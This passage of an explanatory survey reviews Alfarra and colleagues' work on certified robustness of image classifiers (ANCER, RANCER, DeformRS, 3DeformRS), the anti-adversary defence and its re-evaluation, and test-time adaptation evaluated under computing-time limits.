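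Ellipsoids also complicate the memory's rules. Finding the largest ellipsoid inside another one is difficult, so ANCER abstains when a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label. If the input is outside that region but the two regions overlap, the algorithm can shrink the new one to a ball that doesn't overlap the stored ellipsoid. For the published results, the team instead counted every such overlap as an abstention. They say overlaps were rare enough that this made almost no difference.

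Another restriction is that ANCER's ellipsoids can stretch only along the axes of the input space, each of which is a single colour value. If the safe direction combines many pixels, as a gradual change in lighting does, the ellipsoid cannot line up with it. *RANCER*, by Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, removes this restriction by rotating the ellipsoid. Eiras, Torr and Bibi worked on both papers, but Alfarra worked only on ANCER.

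Learning the best rotation for each image would take a lot of computation, since a rotation of a CIFAR-10 image is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, with about 9.4 million entries. RANCER instead computes the Hessian of the network's loss at the image, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in each direction, and uses its eigenvectors as the ellipsoid's axes. It then draws noise as ANCER does, rotates it onto those axes, and optimizes the noise level along each one. Rumezhak and colleagues report that RANCER achieves higher certified accuracy than ANCER on CIFAR-10. The method still needs a memory, and checking whether two ellipsoids overlap takes more computation when they are rotated. The Hessian would be a serious obstacle for larger images, since it has more than 22 billion entries at the usual ImageNet resolution.

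### Rotations and other deformations

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, often by far more than a certified ball or ellipsoid around the original allows. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) certifies classifiers against such changes by adding noise to the pixels' positions instead of their values. The most general version displaces every pixel by a small random amount and resamples the image at the new positions. The smoothed classifier averages the network's scores over many such distortions. The usual formula then gives a certified radius, which bounds the norm of the whole displacement field.

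This covers every kind of distortion, but only when it is very slight. On CIFAR-10 the method certified 60% of images at a radius of 2 pixels. By comparison, shifting an entire 1,024-pixel image by 2 pixels gives a displacement field with a norm of 64.

To certify visible changes, the team added the noise to the parameters of a particular deformation. A rotation has one parameter, the angle, a shift has two, and a general affine map, which can combine rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting, has six. For rotations, the classifier averages its scores over angles drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, and its prediction stays the same for all angles up to λ(pA − pB). If λ is 18°, pA is 0.8 and pB is 0.2, the certificate covers rotations of up to 10.8° in either direction.

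Alfarra and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on ImageNet for all rotations within 10°, using networks trained on rotated images. A 2020 method by Mohapatra and colleagues for the same kind of attack had reached 21.8% on CIFAR-10. Other methods reached up to 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet, but they assume a different attacker, so the comparison is only rough.

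DeformRS certifies against changes in the angle by which the system rotates the original image. An attacker in the physical world would supply an image that is already rotated, and the system would then rotate it again. Resampling an image twice gives slightly different pixels from resampling it once by the combined angle, and the certificate does not account for this discrepancy.

The problem does not arise for point clouds, which represent an object as a list of points in space. Points can move to any position without resampling, and two rotations about the same axis add up exactly. Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to point clouds in *3DeformRS*, with Alfarra as one of three equal first authors. They compared it with 3DCertify, an earlier verification method, on the PointNet network for rotations of 3° about the vertical axis. With 16 points per object, the two methods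 certified similar shares of the correctly classified objects, 98.8% and 97.5%. With 1,024 points, a more realistic number, 3DeformRS certified 100% and 3DCertify 37.1%.

3DeformRS was also faster than 3DCertify. On the same processor, with 64 points per object, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for rotations of 1° and 89,000 for 10°, while 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds for each noise level, whatever the angle.

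However, 3DCertify's guarantee is deterministic and applies to the network itself, while 3DeformRS's guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the network and has a small probability of being wrong. Pérez and colleagues also tried up to 18 noise levels and kept the best one for each object, so the 100% does not describe a single fixed smoothed classifier. Data-dependent smoothing has the same problem. Choosing the best of 18 results, each with a failure probability of 0.001, could also raise that probability to 0.018. This increase is a minor problem, because the team found that much stricter failure probabilities hardly changed the certified accuracy.

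The method takes little compute, so they could compare four networks under many deformations. Ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict robustness. On a set of synthetic objects, PointNet was the least accurate of the four (85.9%) but had an average certified rotation of about 151° around the vertical axis, compared with about 44° for CurveNet, the most accurate (93.8%). This was probably because PointNet had been trained on rotated objects. On scans of real objects, where it had been trained without rotations, its average fell to about 17°. Further experiments supported this explanation. Training on deformed objects usually improved certified accuracy and changed ordinary accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

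### Robustness on unseen domains

All these experiments test a network on the kind of data it trained on. For *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Alfarra and his co-authors trained robust networks on several domains, meaning sets of images that differ in style or origin, and tested them on a domain they had left out. Both empirical and certified robustness carried over to the unseen domain. How well they carried over had little to do with how similar the domains looked, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images.

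FID is better known as a quality score for generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator. The first study in Alfarra's thesis found that FID is one of the scores that can be manipulated. Small pixel changes can give poor images good scores or real photographs bad ones. The more robust version uses a feature network trained to resist such changes.

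## Test-time defence and adaptation, and the cost of computing time

Alfarra and his colleagues have also worked on methods that change an input, or the network itself, while the network is in use. These methods provide no certificate of robustness, so the evidence for them is their measured accuracy, which depends heavily on how it is measured.

### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, propose a defence that needs no training. An attacker typically changes an image step by step to lower the network's confidence in the correct class. The anti-adversary layer sits in front of the network and does the reverse. The network f first classifies the image x, which gives a label ŷ. The layer then looks for a change γ that makes f more confident in ŷ. It starts from γ = 0 and repeats the step

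γ ← γ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γ), ŷ)),

where α is the step size and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when f gives ŷ a high probability. The final answer is f(x + γ). With the usual two steps, this takes three forward and two backward passes through the network instead of one forward pass.

The team tested the layer on networks already trained with adversarial training or a similar method. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and let it change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose by about 19 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best CIFAR-10 network went from 60.5% to 79.2%, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. The layer also helped an ordinary network against attackers who can only send it queries. Under one such attack, with 10,000 queries per image, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was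 4.8% without the layer and 72.7% with it.

The layer offers no certificate. The paper's theorem concerns the number of queries that one particular attack needs, and it assumes that the layer steps along the same direction the attack is trying.

Another reason to doubt the gains is that making a network more confident in a label does not change the label, so an image that fools f also fools the defended classifier. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this and call an attacker who exploits it the least realistic case. They write that the robustness of f is a lower bound on that of the defended classifier, but by the same argument, it is also an upper bound. AutoAttack had already reduced the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 60.5%, and the altered images that fooled that network should fool the defended version too.

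In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-evaluated this defence and eight others. Under RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, the network kept 66.6% accuracy with or without the defence. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases. They conclude that the reported gain came from obfuscation. The layer raises confidence almost everywhere, which leaves little signal for attacks that follow gradients or scores. Athalye and colleagues had found the same weakness in other defences in 2018. Alfarra's team had also tried label-only attacks, and measured 86.0% accuracy with and without the layer, close to the 88.0% on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suspect that the team used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too soon.

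The layer may still slow down an attacker who relies on confidence scores and has no copy of the network, but it doesn't remove any adversarial examples. In Croce and colleagues' measurements, it also made classification eight times slower. None of the nine defences they tested improved much on a good fixed network, four made their network weaker, and the slowest multiplied the running time by 518.

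### Adapting to changed conditions

Test-time adaptation (TTA) applies similar techniques to accidental changes such as blur, noise or fog, using the unlabelled images that arrive during use.

TENT, a method from 2020, is a simple example. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature, divide by a standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. TENT replaces the means and standard deviations from training with those of the incoming batch, and adjusts the scales and shifts by gradient descent. For each image it computes the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

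H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

which is high when the network is undecided. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of about 1.03, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 about 0.39. TENT takes a gradient step that lowers the average entropy over the batch, then carries the adjusted network over to the next batch. The hope is that a network which becomes more decided on the new data also becomes more accurate.

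AdaBN, from 2017, is even simpler. It replaces the means and standard deviations but leaves the scales and shifts unchanged, so it needs no gradients and takes almost no extra time.

### A stream that does not wait

Researchers usually test TTA methods on a stream of images that delivers each new batch only after the method has adapted to the previous one and made its predictions. A method's speed therefore doesn't affect its score. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stream that runs at constant speed instead. Alfarra worked on the project partly as an intern at Intel.

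If the stream delivers r batches per second and method g can process R, the relative adaptation speed is

C(g) = r/R, rounded up to a whole number.

A method with C(g) = 3 adapts to one batch in the time the stream delivers three. It adapts to every third batch, and the most recently adapted version of the network classifies the other two as they arrive. If C(g) = 1 for every method, the new protocol is the same as the old one. The team timed each method during the test because some methods skip the adaptation step for some inputs.

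They compared 15 methods from 2017 to 2023, mainly on three large datasets. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, ImageNet-3DCC has corruptions that take the depth of the scene into account, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The table gives average error rates on ImageNet-C, in per cent, for a standard ResNet-50 network that is reset for each corruption. The 50,000 images for each corruption make up 781 batches of 64 and one of 16. The third column is calculated from the average C(g), so it is approximate.

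| Method | C(g) | Batches adapted to, of 782 | Error, stream waits | Error, constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| AdaBN | 1 | 782 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| TENT | 3 | 261 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SHOT | 3 | 261 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| EATA | 3 | 261 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| SAR | 8 | 98 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| TTAC-NQ | 12 | 66 | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| MEMO | 54 | about 15 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| CoTTA | 103 | 8 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
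| DDA | 810 | 1 | 64.4 | 82.0 |

MEMO works on single images, so its figure represents about 926 of the 50,000 images. It makes several altered copies of each image and adjusts the network until its predictions for them are confident and consistent. DDA runs each image through a diffusion model, an image generator used here to try to undo the corruption. It is still processing the first batch when the stream ends, so its error is the same as with no adaptation.

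### Speed and accuracy

Alfarra and colleagues emphasise that SHOT, from 2020, beats SAR, from 2023, when computing time is taken into account. SAR is ahead by 3.7 points when the data stream waits for each method, but SHOT is ahead by 4.3 when data arrive at a constant speed. Speed alone does not determine the ranking, however. TENT, SHOT and EATA all have a C(g) of 3, yet EATA has the lowest error under both protocols, 3.5 points below SHOT at constant speed. AdaBN never misses a batch but still does worse than all three.

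EATA does well because it adapts only to images that look reliable and not redundant, and it selects them from the forward pass, before any heavy computation. SAR also filters images, but it needs gradients to do so, which takes time. According to the paper's text, a simple method called BN beats SAR by 1.7 points at constant speed, but the paper's own results contradict this, with an error of 66.7% for BN and 63.4% for SAR.

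SHOT improves slightly when it adapts to fewer batches. It fine-tunes the part of the network that extracts features, and the team suggests that doing this on every batch may be unnecessary. The effect is larger when the corruptions follow one another without a reset. Averaged over 11 orderings, TENT's error was 84.6% when the stream waited for it and 65.6% when the stream ran at constant speed, probably because TENT overfits to the early corruptions when it adapts to every batch. EATA's error barely changed (56.4% and 57.7%). *SNAP* (2025) reports competitive accuracy with much rarer adaptation, based on only 1% of the stream.

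The ranking depends partly on the set-up. When the network was a vision transformer, constant speed raised SAR's error by 10.7 points and TENT's by 6.1, but SAR's was still much lower (54.5% against 61.1%). With batches of 128 images, SHOT did better than EATA. Tuning also affects the ranking. With the best of four learning rates, TENT's error at constant speed averaged 55.9% on four corruptions, close to SHOT's 55.2% on the same four.

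### How fast the stream should be

The protocol sets the speed of the stream by assuming that the unadapted network classifies each batch in exactly the time the next one takes to arrive. Alfarra and colleagues make this assumption "without loss of generality", but it affects the results. A slower network gets a slower stream, whereas a camera delivers frames at the same rate whatever network processes them. The assumption also leaves no spare time, so any method that takes noticeably longer than plain classification has to miss batches. While a method is adapting, a second copy of the network has to classify the batches it misses, without slowing the first.

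The team compared five methods while slowing the stream down by factors of up to 16. EATA was best at every speed. SAR was second best when the stream was at least eight times slower, and second worst when it was at most two times slower. SHOT rose from last place to second as the stream sped up.

The team also tested the methods without the second copy, replacing the prediction for every missed batch with a random guess. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a guess is wrong 99.9% of the time. TENT answers a third of the batches with an error of about 61.6% and guesses the rest, which should give an overall error of about 87%, and the team measured 87.0%. EATA's error was 85.3% and SAR's was 92.6%, both worse than the unadapted network's 82.0%. AdaBN's error stayed at 68.5%. So EATA's lead at full stream speed depends on having a second copy of the network. Random guessing is a harsh substitute,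 though, because a system processing video, for instance, could repeat its last answer.

### Deadlines in milliseconds

In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) build on the single-network version. They measure time in milliseconds, so the deadline can depend on the application instead of the network. They also criticise the rounding in C(g). If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, a method that takes 101 milliseconds and one that takes 200 both miss every other batch, and a method that finishes just after a batch arrives has to wait for the next one.

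In their protocol, a buffer holds the latest batch until the next one arrives, so a method can start on it as soon as it finishes the previous one. On their graphics card, ETA, a variant of EATA that does not need the training data, takes 97.7 milliseconds per batch. When a batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, just above the time for plain classification, ETA processes 41% of the batches. It would process 33% if its processing time were rounded up to a whole number of intervals between batches. AdaBN takes 41.1 milliseconds, so the same rounding would make it miss half the batches, but with the buffer it misses fewer than 3%.

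A missed batch scores zero, so the overall score is the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on them. At this tightest deadline, ETA scores 0.41 × 45.6%, or 18.7%, barely above the unadapted network's 18.2%. AdaBN scores 30.8%, and to match it ETA would need about 75% accuracy on the batches it processes, far more than any TTA method achieves on ImageNet-C. When batches arrive four times more slowly, the ranking is almost the same as with a stream that waits for the method to finish.

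Sreeram and colleagues add a situation in which a user waits for each answer, which loses value with delay. In another, a device has a fixed total time for adaptation, after which the network no longer changes. With one second for adaptation, five of the six gradient-based methods stopped after about 50 batches or fewer and left the network at 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing. The exception was SHOT-IM, a variant of SHOT, which kept 32.2% accuracy because it retains the means and standard deviations from training.

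Across 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, the method that was usually best without a limit came first in only 29. ETA came first in 103, mostly when the limits were moderately loose. These results support Alfarra and colleagues' main point that rankings without time limits are a poor guide, and partly support their good result for EATA. They also confirm that very tight deadlines favour methods like AdaBN. The main comparison used default settings and a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

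In *Tempora*'s measurements, TENT has its prediction ready after 41 milliseconds and spends the next 56 updating the network, so a system could deliver predictions on time if it moved the updates into the background. *Caravan*, which Kralik, Zhao and colleagues presented at ICLR's *3rd Workshop on Test-Time Updates* (2026), does this on a single graphics processor, with one high-priority process for predictions and two low-priority ones for updates. Because the updates arrive late, the system filters out images with uncertain predictions or conflicting gradients. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, they report up to 6.8 times lower delay than methods that predict and update in turn, and 1.99% higher accuracy. This makes it more plausible that a network can keep predicting while it adapts, as Alfarra's protocol assumes, though the updates still use some of the shared processor's capacity.

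### The same test for continual learning

Alfarra had already co-authored a similar study of continual learning, in which a network keeps training on a stream of labelled data. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) used 39 million photographs, ordered by time stamp. At each step the network predicts which of 712 places each of 128 new photographs comes from, then receives the correct answers and may train on them. Slow methods miss training steps while older versions of their networks go on predicting. The team measured computation in arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so the results do not depend on the hardware.

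Their baseline trains on each new batch together with 128 photographs chosen at random from earlier ones it has stored. It beat all six published methods, with an average accuracy of 20.3%. The next best method, which takes the same computing time, reached 19.4%, and the slowest, which takes about six times as long, reached 9.1%.

Running the stream at exactly the baseline's speed is open to objection, so the team also slowed it to suit each computationally demanding method and let the baseline use the extra time for more training steps. The baseline still beat the most demanding method by 17 points. This is stronger evidence for simplicity than the TTA result, where EATA's more elaborate approach improves results in most conditions.

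### Missing sound or pictures, and a growing field

Alfarra later applied TTA to egocentric video, which comes from a camera worn on the body. A network trained on both pictures and sound may have to work with only one of them, for example when a microphone is off. According to the contribution statement of *Test-Time Adaptation for Combating Missing Modalities in Egocentric Videos* (Ramazanova, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), Alfarra started the project by treating this as a TTA problem and proposed the objective that the team's method, MiDl, optimises. Ramazanova led the implementation and experiment design.

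TTA also gained its own workshop series, starting with CVPR's *1st Workshop on Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which discussed whether more data and computation during training could ever be enough. Alfarra helped organise ICML's *2nd Workshop on Test-Time Adaptation* in 2025. His fellow organisers included Francesco Croce and Evan Shelhamer, who had both worked on the re-evaluation of the anti-adversary layer.

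### Why the gains are not guarantees

Researchers measured the gains from TTA as averages over test sets with known labels. In real use there are no labels, so nobody can check directly whether an adaptation step has helped. Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, point out that methods like TENT minimise entropy in place of using labels, and that this can make a network more certain of wrong answers.

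Adaptation also raised the error in some cases, which averages can obscure. AdaBN reduced the average error on ImageNet-C from 82.0% to 68.5%, but raised it from 82.1% to 85.0% on images with defocus blur. SHOT raised the error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 70.3%, even when the stream waited. TENT's 84.6% error on the long sequence of corruptions was also higher than the unadapted network's. On a stream of small images where both the corruptions and the mix of classes changed, a method called RoTTA cut the error from 43.5% to 26.5% when the stream waited, but raised it to 49.0% when the stream moved at constant speed.

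One response is to check each update before accepting it. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) reports that its method lowered accuracy by 3.35 points on average when it accepted every update, and raised it by 1.69 points with such a check. The same check worked badly for TENT, accepting only 4.3% of updates and keeping 0.6% of the available gain.

A smoothing certificate applies to one fixed base classifier, so a certificate computed before TENT adjusts the network's scales and shifts does not cover the updated network. Certifying that network would require repeating the sampling for each image.
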